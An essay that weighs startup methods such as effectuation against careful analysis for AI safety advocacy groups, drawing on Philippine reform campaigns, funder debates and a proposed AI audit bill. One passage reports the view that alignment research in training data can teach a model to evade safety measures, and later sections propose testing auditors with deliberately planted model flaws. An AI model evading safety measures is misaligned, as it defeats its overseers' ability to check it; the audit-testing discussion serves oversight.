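A group may have to decide before any of this evidence arrives because its funding is running out. PauseAI UK's parent organization had agreed to fund it only until the end of June 2026, which is far too soon to learn whether a mass movement can win a pause. In a year, a funded group can learn whether it has the right message and audience, and perhaps the right tactic. It should tell its funders at the start what it can learn in that time, and agree with them on which of those results will decide whether they renew the grant.

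## Letting partners shape the goal

Like funders, legislators and partner organizations can change an advocacy group's plans. A legislator who offers to sponsor a bill may want to add a clause of her own, and an organization that lends its name to a campaign usually wants a say in its demands. Founders who use effectuation welcome this kind of influence from anyone who has made a commitment.

This part of effectuation seems the easiest to carry over to advocacy, because politicians have always built coalitions in much the same way. But a group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe has less freedom to let its purpose change than a founder, who can let her product change as long as somebody pays for it.

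### Public goals that people built together

Saras Sarasvathy and Anusha Ramesh applied effectuation to public problems in *An Effectual Model of Collective Action for Addressing Sustainability Challenges* (2019). In a collective action problem, everybody would gain from a joint effort, but each person would rather leave the work to others. Climate change is the standard example, and the Darden School of Business presents the model as a response to national climate pledges that fall far short of stopping global warming. People using effectuation would start with what they control, perhaps one town's buildings, without waiting for a treaty that binds everyone. They would then look for others willing to commit something to the next step.

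This approach suits climate change better than AI. A town that halves its emissions helps a little even if its neighbors do nothing, but voluntary audits don't protect anyone from an AI developer that refuses them.

Sarasvathy also argues that almost every new goal worth pursuing began as an agreement within a very small group, then spread to larger groups until it became part of law or custom. Her examples are women's suffrage, same-sex marriage and the idea of human rights. If she is right, the people who started these movements would have given up if they had relied on an early test of public demand.

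That seems plausible for the early years of a movement, but her examples don't show partners changing the goal. People joined the suffrage campaign to win votes for women. The marriage campaigners kept the same demand for decades and used research to choose their message. The examples also leave out the small groups whose agreements never spread.

### A two-page land law

The most direct attempt to use entrepreneurial methods to change laws comes from the Philippines, where Jaime Faustino of The Asia Foundation, a nonprofit development organization, finds and supports small teams of local reformers. He and his colleagues call this approach *development entrepreneurship*. *Aiding Institutional Reform in Developing Countries* (Booth 2014) describes two laws that such teams helped to pass.

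One law concerned land titles. About 12 million plots in the Philippines had no title, and roughly 70 percent of them were residential. Getting a title usually required an expensive court case. If a poor family had no title, local bosses could threaten to evict it for voting the wrong way.

A team began working on the problem in October 2006 with a grant from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Its leading members came to include Calixto Chikiamco, a newspaper columnist who wrote about property rights, and Erwin Tiamson, a lawyer who had run the government's land-mapping bureau. The team didn't know at first what to ask for, and in early 2007 it considered title insurance, a presidential decree on mapping, a softer version of an existing land bill, and a faster way to issue titles for homes.

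The members couldn't agree, so in July Faustino divided them into two groups. One tried a digital land registry in Cebu City and abandoned it 15 months later. The national registration agency had its own plans for digital records and discouraged its local staff from helping. The other group worked on a two-page bill that would let officials issue titles for homes through a simple procedure like the one they already used for farmland. The grant didn't commit Faustino to particular results, so he could report the failed registry to USAID as a lesson learned.

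The team then listed everyone with an interest in the bill and recorded each one's position, influence, and willingness to use *political capital*, such as favors and reputation, to affect the outcome. To build support, it persuaded associations of small banks that land titles would be good for their business, which the banks hadn't realized. The chairman of one association also owned one of the largest national radio stations, so politicians preparing for the 2010 elections paid attention to the association's endorsement. A relative introduced Chikiamco to an influential congressman who was worried about uncontrolled logging. Chikiamco gave him two books on property rights, which he apparently read on a flight, and the congressman steered the bill quickly through the House.

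Some partners changed the bill's text. One senator was concerned that many public schools had no secure title to their land, and supported the bill once the team added a clause about schools. The team also limited the size of eligible plots so that the bill wouldn't seem to favor big landowners. The team inserted a clause letting local land offices issue titles, but withdrew the clause when a congressman noticed it and threatened to stop supporting the bill.

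USAID's grant ended in October 2008. The team bid for the agency's next project and lost, partly because reviewers doubted that Congress would pass the bill soon. The members worked without the grant for a year, living on their other income, until USAID resumed its support. Congress approved the bill in December 2009, and President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo signed it the following March. Officials soon issued up to 14 times as many residential titles a year as before.

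### Where the method came from

*Development Entrepreneurship* (Faustino and Booth, 2014) summarizes Sarasvathy's five principles and describes lean startup at some length. But these theories probably served more to explain the reforms than to guide them. The land team started work about five years before Ries published *The Lean Startup*, and the paper presents its method as lessons from reforms that had already succeeded.

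Faustino and Booth also change what they borrow from effectuation. They turn affordable loss into advice to make many small bets and learn from the failures, which is closer to lean startup. They make the goal depend on more than what partners offer. A reform must be "technically sound", meaning that it would change how people behave, spread beyond the first site and last without aid money. It must also be "politically possible". Both judgments are forecasts, and they admit that reformers have to rely on educated guesses.

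Advocacy groups could copy their measure of progress. Like Ries, they distrust vanity metrics such as event attendance. The Philippine campaigns measured progress by the share of influential members of Congress who had spent political capital on some version of the bill. This is a stricter test of commitment than signatures like those ControlAI collected.

### Who judged the results

Most of the people who wrote about the land law had a connection to it. Chikiamco co-wrote the first detailed history, a chapter in The Asia Foundation's *Built on dreams, grounded in reality*, and Faustino was on the book's editorial team. The Asia Foundation and the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, commissioned Booth's study, and Faustino commented on drafts. Green (2015) called Faustino and Booth's paper "outstanding" in *Is this the best paper yet on Doing Development Differently*, but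 he had commented on earlier versions.

The rise in titles is well documented in the government's own figures, but it is less clear that development entrepreneurship caused it. Booth compares the team with a larger project that the World Bank, Australia and the Philippine government ran over the same period. That project backed a 22-page bill to reform the titling of all kinds of land and merge the work of two agencies. The registration agency reportedly had a whole team working to prevent it, and the bill stalled in the Senate. The project's last phase alone cost US$10 million and A$28 million.

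Booth treats this failure as strong evidence of what would have happened without the entrepreneurs. The failure does suggest that the larger bill was too ambitious. But the two efforts differed in their demands as well as their methods, so a conventional project might also have succeeded if it had backed the two-page bill.

Booth also chose the two laws because they were good examples of the method. According to The Asia Foundation's *Philippines Development Entrepreneurship* (2024), the method had contributed to more than 100 policy reforms by March 2024. To judge how well it works, a funder would also need to know how many attempts failed and how many of the reforms would have happened anyway.

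### A group with only one goal

Even if the method worked in the Philippines, a group with a narrower purpose may not be able to use it.

1. Founders benefit from effectuation because they can accept most of the commitments people offer them.
2. They can accept these commitments because almost any product that pays will serve their purpose.
3. An AI safety group has one purpose, and most of its possible partners care more about something else.
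4. The group must therefore either refuse most commitments, which leaves it little of the method to use, or accept them and drift away from its purpose.

Sarasvathy largely agrees with the claims about founders. She writes that effectual entrepreneurs are "explicitly open to changing their goals". She reassures those who hate to give up their own idea, saying they can return to it once they can afford to. The founder who wanted a laboratory had to wait years, and an AI safety group may not have that long.

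A group can drift a long way through changes that each seem reasonable. Suppose it accepts any change that keeps at least 80 percent of its current plan's value in preventing a catastrophe. After five such changes, the plan could be worth as little as

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent

of what it was worth at the start, although the group never broke its rule. It could prevent this by comparing each new version with the original plan instead of the latest one.

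A defender of effectuation can reply that the group's final goal can stay fixed while its demands, allies and arguments change. Sarasvathy's theory allows for this, because it treats an action as more effectual the less it relies on prediction, whether the action starts from means or from a goal. One of her examples has a fixed goal, which is getting people to take COVID-19 vaccines. This required persuasion, regulation and bargaining over incentives, all of which governments could vary without changing the goal.

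The land reform also supports this reply. The team wanted secure property rights throughout, but it gave up on the roughly 30 percent of untitled plots that weren't residential and left the government agencies as they were. Its political allies changed only details of the bill.

The team's funder, USAID, later diverted it much more than the allies had. After the law passed, the team wanted local governments to issue titles too, which it thought would do the most good. But USAID was more interested in whether people with titles could get bank loans, and it replaced the grant with a contract. By 2013 the team was helping small banks promote titles to their customers. A funder who writes a contract can decide how the staff spend their time, which is more influence than a senator has by asking for a clause in a bill.

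The reply only partly answers the objection, because it brings back some of the forecasting that effectuation was meant to avoid. A founder learns that a partner's idea suits her purpose when the partner pays, but a safety group has to predict whether a changed demand would still lower the risk. A partner's commitment is not evidence that it would.

### Matching demands to people who already care

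The three people who want outside audits of AI developers could act on this reply by separating their purpose from their demand for audits. They might decide that any law they support must get information about the most powerful models to someone outside the company who can act on it. Then they could look for legislators whose existing interests fit that purpose. The partners in the table are invented.

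| Possible partner | Offer | Change she wants | The group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator who has worked to protect whistleblowers in banks | To sponsor a bill | Protect AI whistleblowers now and leave audits for later | Yes, if employees can report serious dangers as well as crimes |
| A representative on a defense committee | To hold a hearing | Audit only the models that the military buys | Yes, as a start, if the law doesn't rule out wider audits |
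| A senator worried about deepfakes | To co-sponsor the bill | Add a section on labeling AI-made videos | Yes, if it takes little time and brings no new opponents |
| A representative worried about costs to business | A deciding vote in committee | Let companies audit themselves | No |

The whistleblower bill shows why the group needs to know exactly what it is protecting. Auditors and employees can both reveal dangers that a company has hidden, so the bill could serve the same purpose as an audit law. But if it protected only people who report illegal acts, it would cover very little, because few laws govern AI models. The group can let the senator choose the title, the arguments and most of the text, as long as the bill protects employees who report dangers as well as illegal acts.

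The deepfake section does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, much as the clause on schools did nothing for homeowners. Such an addition is harmless if it wins a vote and leaves the main provision intact. But if the staff spend the next year defending the deepfake labels, the organization has drifted from its goal.

The group accepts three of these four offers, but real legislators may make fewer acceptable ones. A group could check this by recording every offer it receives. If it has to refuse nine out of ten, the objection applies to it, and it should stop expecting partners to supply its strategy.

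### Money from AI companies

The companies the law would regulate may be the partners with the most to give. Booth's other case, a 2012 law that raised taxes on alcohol and tobacco, comes closest to this problem. The existing taxes hadn't kept up with inflation, and a pack of cigarettes could cost as little as five US cents. One company, formed when Philip Morris merged with a local firm, controlled more than 90 percent of the cigarette market and had powerful allies in Congress.

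A small nonprofit, Action for Economic Reforms, led much of the campaign. It worked with doctors and anti-smoking groups, and helped broker a compromise with politicians linked to the San Miguel beer company. The campaign also had a tacit alliance with British American Tobacco, a newcomer at a disadvantage in the Philippine market. The law passed the Senate by 10 votes to 9. In 2013 revenue from the taxes rose by 85.6 percent, or about $1.2 billion, and most of the increase went to health care for the poor.

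The reformers could work with a tobacco company because the alliance was narrow. The company presumably wanted to weaken its dominant rival while the reformers wanted higher taxes, and one bill could do both. The reformers also had other sources of money. Action for Economic Reforms relied on members' subscriptions, anti-tobacco funding from Bloomberg, and two grants from The Asia Foundation, so no single funder could easily direct it.

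An AI developer that already pays for outside audits might support a law that forces its rivals to do the same. An advocacy group could welcome that support, after checking that the company hadn't shaped the standard so that only its own audits would pass.

Taking the company's money is much riskier. Suppose a group spends $500,000 a year, and the company offers to provide $300,000 of that with no conditions. The group would lose 60 percent of its budget if it fell out with the company, and its staff would know this whenever they wrote about the company's models. Legislators might also trust the group less, and opponents could use the gift to cast doubt on other safety groups.

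A group whose main demand is a law to restrain a company should normally accept that company's public support for a bill but refuse its money. The best argument for taking the money is that the group might otherwise close, as the Center for AI Policy did. A small gift among many others would also leave the group fairly independent, but it would still invite suspicion.

### Opponents make commitments too

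Sarasvathy tells founders that they needn't worry about competitors once committed partners have paid for the next step. An advocacy group can't follow this advice, because its opponents can spend money to block that step. It has to weigh the commitments it gains from partners against those it provokes from opponents. The tobacco campaign had a popular cause, a broad coalition and the president's support, yet the opposing lobby came within one vote of defeating it.

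Opponents shape a demand as much as partners do. The land team left farmland out of its bill because powerful families would have fought it, and left the agencies alone because their staff would have fought any changes. This was sensible because the team could still help most of the people it cared about. An AI safety group can similarly avoid opposition from universities and small firms by limiting its bill to the largest developers. But it can't exempt those developers, because it worries most about their models, so it should expect a fight more like the one over tobacco than the one over land reform.

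The land team also avoided opposition by working quietly. Booth writes that its coalition building was "neither open nor transparent", and on at least one occasion the team helped move the bill away from a committee likely to resist it. An AI safety group that did this might gain a vote, but the damage could be much greater if a journalist found out, because other groups depend on the same legislators' trust.

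A new partner can also bring new opponents. Before accepting the section on deepfakes, the three people should ask which companies it would require to label videos and whether those companies have so far ignored the bill. If the section wins one senator but gives a large video platform a reason to hire lobbyists against the bill, they should turn it down, even if they badly need a co-sponsor.

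## Whether a policy that wins support is a good policy

The three people who want outside audits could find every partner they need and pass their bill, yet leave AI as dangerous as before or even make it more dangerous. Legislators wouldn't learn which effect the bill had by voting for it.

The gas seller's customers in Dar es Salaam cook with her gas the evening they buy it, and they don't buy a refill if it disappoints them. A smoke alarm is harder to judge because a broken one looks just like a working one until there is a fire. Markets partly solve this problem, because insurers lose money when alarms fail and a laboratory can test a hundred of them with smoke.

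A legislator who sponsors an audit bill gets thanks and news coverage when she announces it. Years may pass before anyone knows whether the audits catch anything dangerous, and by then she may have left office. Her support is good evidence that the bill suits her voters and her party, but very little evidence that it would reduce the risk from AI.

A group that tests its demands carefully can therefore become steadily better at getting the wrong law passed. Suppose the three people show different drafts of their bill to 20 offices and get these invented results.

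| What the draft lets an auditor do | Offices that support it |
|---|---|
| Read the safety documents that the company chooses to show | 13 |
| Test the finished model and publish the results | 8 |
| Test the model before release and delay the release if it fails | 4 |

If the group chooses by counting supporters, it will pick the draft that asks least of the companies, and later rounds of testing will probably lead it toward similarly weak drafts. The strictest draft isn't necessarily the best either, since delaying one company's release might let a less careful rival release its model first.

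### Green-Lowe's case for acting now

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued in 2025 that people worried about AI already knew enough about which laws would help. He estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and he thought it should have more advocates than researchers.

1. Some AI policies would clearly do more good than harm.
2. Advocacy makes a policy more likely to pass.
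3. People learn advocacy mainly by doing it, so more research won't produce better advocates.
4. Laws take years to pass and enforce, and there may not be many years left.

He concluded that funders should move money and staff from research to advocacy immediately.

Green-Lowe defended the first premise with an argument about incentives. Executives who release a model early get a larger share of the benefits than of any harm that results. A law could correct this by making them consult someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He put the cost of a strict version at $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry, less than 1 percent of the industry's revenue in 2025. He conceded that such a law might go out of date, but thought it would protect people in the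 meantime.

For the second premise, he thinks that if a donor added 30 percent to a campaign's resources, the only reasonable prediction is that its chance of success would rise. The weak correlations between resources and results in Washington suggest that the rise may be small, but with so much at stake, a small rise could be enough for his argument.

He compared an advocate who only writes papers to a pediatrician who hopes to master her job by publishing in medical journals. He calculated that even a bill with massive support, introduced in May 2025, might not produce working regulations until October 2027. Without that support, he expected regulations to start changing companies' behavior around 2030.

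Advocates learn things from practice that they can't learn from reading. But they mostly learn how to win support, which doesn't help them tell a good law from a bad one. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that premise. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might instead raise it by favoring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He called this *sign uncertainty*, meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

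A footnote gives an example. A $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value is

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

The risk of harm halves the value of the grant but leaves it positive. A funder should turn it down if it has better uses for the money, but an advocacy group should go ahead if it has no better project. The two can therefore agree completely about a policy and disagree about whether to campaign for it.

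Muehlhauser sounded more pessimistic the following year. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021), he wrote that after hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, he had found "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue", and perhaps less than a few years earlier. They didn't even agree whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He advised people to build skills and credibility, for example by working in government, so that they could help when the most important decisions came. He guessed this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, so it may already have started.

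Muehlhauser partly changed his mind as AI advanced. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he favored independent testing of the most advanced models, incident reports, licenses for developers and clearer liability for harm, among other measures. Several of these are close to what Green-Lowe wanted. But he warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could do more harm than good. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

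The same post shows how quickly such judgments can change. A year earlier, he had weakly favored government subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. New analyses had since led him to weakly believe that the subsidies would do harm, partly because they would probably speed up AI. A group campaigning for them during that year would have counted every new supporter as progress.

In July 2026 Muehlhauser began handing over US policy grants at the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, to Caleb Watney (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney still finds it "surprisingly hard" to know which technical limits a government should enforce today. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers generally wanted developers to include alignment research in training data so that models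 would understand what people wanted from them. Many now want developers to leave it out because it can also teach a model how to evade safety measures. A law based on the earlier view could have wrongly required developers to include this research.

Watney still wants people to draft and vet laws now, so the laws are ready when a crisis makes Congress act quickly. He also wants institutions that can notice and correct mistakes. He sees "essentially no downside" to properly funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that assesses AI progress, at about $84 million a year. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends building up the government's abilities while avoiding too much regulation in the short term.

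### Where they disagree

Muehlhauser doubts the first premise. He could accept the second and still hesitate, because effective advocacy also makes harmful laws more likely to pass. He and Green-Lowe nearly agree on the third, since both want people to learn politics through experience. But someone in a government job can learn that way without choosing a bill to campaign for.

Green-Lowe doubts that waiting will settle the question. Muehlhauser admits that several people, himself included, had spent years looking for more clarity and found little, which supports Green-Lowe's doubt. The change of view in 2023 may have come more from watching AI advance than from research.

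A group can also use Muehlhauser's figures to judge when a delay is worthwhile. A bill that, if it passes, has a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm is worth 20 units on average. If a year of research would expose half of the harmful cases, the group could drop the bill in those cases, and the average would rise to 30. But if the delay cut the bill's chance of passing by more than a third, the group would lose more by waiting than it gained.

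Green-Lowe is least convincing when he argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that any of a wide range of regulations would be better than none, since high stakes also make a bad law more harmful. He is more convincing on incentives, where he explains how a particular law would help. That argument supports an audit by someone who can find problems and make the company respond. It gives much less support to the most popular of the three drafts, which could do harm if a company used an easy audit to argue against further rules.

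### What China learned from policy trials

Analysis alone may not settle whether audits work, but a government can learn by trying them. In a *pilot*, it applies a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere. A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Where states pass different laws, researchers can compare the results.

China has run one of the largest programs of policy pilots. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. The central government wanted representative test sites so the results would apply to the rest of the country. Yet more than 80 percent of the experiments took place in sites that were richer than the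 places left out. Random selection would have produced this result only about half the time.

Political careers explained nearly half of this bias. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part in trials, and ministers' patronage ties affected which places they chose. Local governments also spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area during a trial, and politicians hoping for promotion added the most. This extra spending didn't appear when the policy went nationwide, so the trials made some policies look better than they were.

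The central government didn't fully correct for either problem. Policies tried in richer places were more likely to become national policy. So were policies whose test sites received unexpected money from land sales during the trial, although the money had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After a policy went nationwide, the places that resembled its test sites benefited most. Wang and Yang reported the same main findings in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

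This kind of bias may be smaller in the United States, since Wang and Yang cite research that found only a limited amount among the states that lead in adopting new policies. But a pilot of AI audits could easily repeat both mistakes. If the pilot were voluntary, the most careful companies would probably join, and they might assign their best engineers to help the auditors until it ended. Choosing companies by lottery wouldn't solve the first problem, because so few build the largest models that those chosen could still differ greatly from the rest. It would be better to include every such company from the start and give auditors no more time or money than the final law would provide.

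### What state AI laws can show

Comparing states could show more about AI laws whose effects stay within a state, such as a rule on how local hospitals use AI, than about laws that change the models themselves. A company usually releases the same model across the country, so a California law that makes a model safer also protects people in Texas. Researchers who found no difference between the two states might wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing.

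Officials can still learn a lot by watching what companies do under a single state's law. The table covers California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, and SB 813, which provides for independent assessors. The times are rough estimates.

| Question | When an answer is likely | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies follow their published safety plans? | Within a year or two | A company can write a plan that is easy to follow |
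| Do companies report serious incidents? | Within a year or two | More reports may mean more incidents or more honesty |
| Do companies fix the problems that assessors find? | After assessors start work, perhaps in 2028 | Assessors may miss the most dangerous problems |
| Has the law prevented a catastrophe? | Probably never | There may be no catastrophe with or without the law |

Even a long wait wouldn't help much with the last question. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a law and 0.5 percent with a law that works. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent if the law does nothing and 95 percent if it works. Someone who began with even odds that the law worked should be only about 51 percent confident after those ten years.

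Officials could learn more by testing the assessors directly. They could ask engineers to hide a dangerous flaw in a model and see whether an assessor finds it. The results would come within months. The test would cover only flaws that people know how to plant, but if assessors missed most of those, nobody should trust them to find the others.

A sunset clause makes mistakes easier to correct, but an early expiry date can leave legislators with little evidence. If a law signed this autumn expired after three years, and its assessors began work in January 2028, legislators would have less than two years of assessments when they voted on renewal. Companies would have good reason to behave well until that vote, and opponents would get another chance to defeat the law. An advocacy group might do better to ask for a public review after three years and an expiry date several years later.

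Laws that produce information deserve special attention when a group is unsure what else to ask for. Incident reports can show which dangers are growing, and legislators can repeal a reporting requirement fairly easily if it proves useless. But if a group spends three years winning that requirement and three more on a stronger law that responds to the reports, the second law may come too late. Green-Lowe's estimate of how long regulations take is a good reason to draft the stronger bill before the reports arrive.

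### Advice to people founding AI safety projects

Practical advice to founders of AI safety projects now tries to combine quick tests with reasoning about benefit. One rule of thumb is

impact = adoption × effectiveness,

where effectiveness means the good that a project does for each unit of adoption. Founders can improve adoption with the quick tests that Ries recommended. They have to estimate effectiveness mainly by reasoning, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of catastrophe in time to act on it.

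For an advocacy group, adoption means support for its bill, and effectiveness means what the law would do. Effectiveness can be negative, in which case winning more support does more harm. A group with hundreds of supporters for a harmful bill may never suspect that something is wrong, whereas a startup that attracts only 12 users in six months knows it has a problem.

Founders are also poor judges of their own effectiveness. A person who dreads making AI more dangerous may decide that her work is safe without really checking. One suggested remedy is to imagine that her work has done harm, and what she would do next, before asking how likely that harm is.

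Founders also need to be careful about acting alone. When several groups separately consider a risky project, the one that most overestimates its benefits is most likely to go ahead, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. If four well-informed groups have declined to campaign for a bill, a founder should find out why before she starts, which usually takes only a few phone calls. The groups may know of a serious flaw, or each may have assumed somebody else was already doing the work.

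No trial has tested whether founders who follow this advice reduce risk more than others. The Tanzanian entrepreneurs who worked out a theory before testing it earned more, but they could check their theories against sales. An advocacy group needs critics to do some of that checking, preferably including some who oppose its bill.

### Dividing the work on an audit bill

The three people could divide the work on their bill as follows.

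| Question | Method | When |
|---|---|---|
| How would an audit prevent a catastrophe, and how could it cause harm? | Analysis, with outside critics | Two weeks, before the first briefing |
| Which clauses must the bill keep? | Analysis | The same two weeks |
| Which legislators and arguments can win support? | Tests in emails and briefings | The next few months |
| Can auditors find dangerous flaws? | Tests with planted flaws | The same months |
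| Is an amended bill still worth passing? | Analysis, starting from the list of essential clauses | Before accepting each amendment |
| Do companies fix what auditors find? | Observation | After the law takes effect |

The group would first write down each step by which the law is supposed to lower risk. An auditor has to see the model, recognize the danger and tell somebody who can stop the release, and the company then has to fix the problem. The draft that 13 offices liked fails at the first step, because the company chooses what the auditor sees. The group should drop it before showing it to any legislator, however popular it might be.

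Under one of the other two drafts, auditors can do no more than publish their results after the model is finished, so the law depends on customers, regulators or journalists to make the company respond. The other draft lets auditors delay a release, so it depends on the auditors being right. The group could ask critics which assumption is weaker, then take one or both drafts to the 20 offices.

Meanwhile, the group could ask a university laboratory to plant 20 flaws in small models and invite several audit firms to look for them. If the best firm found 16, the group would have a much better reason to ask for the power to delay releases. If the best firm found only three, the group should stop asking for that power for now, even if legislators had begun to support it. The group could instead campaign for incident reports and for public money to improve audits, and repeat the test a year later.
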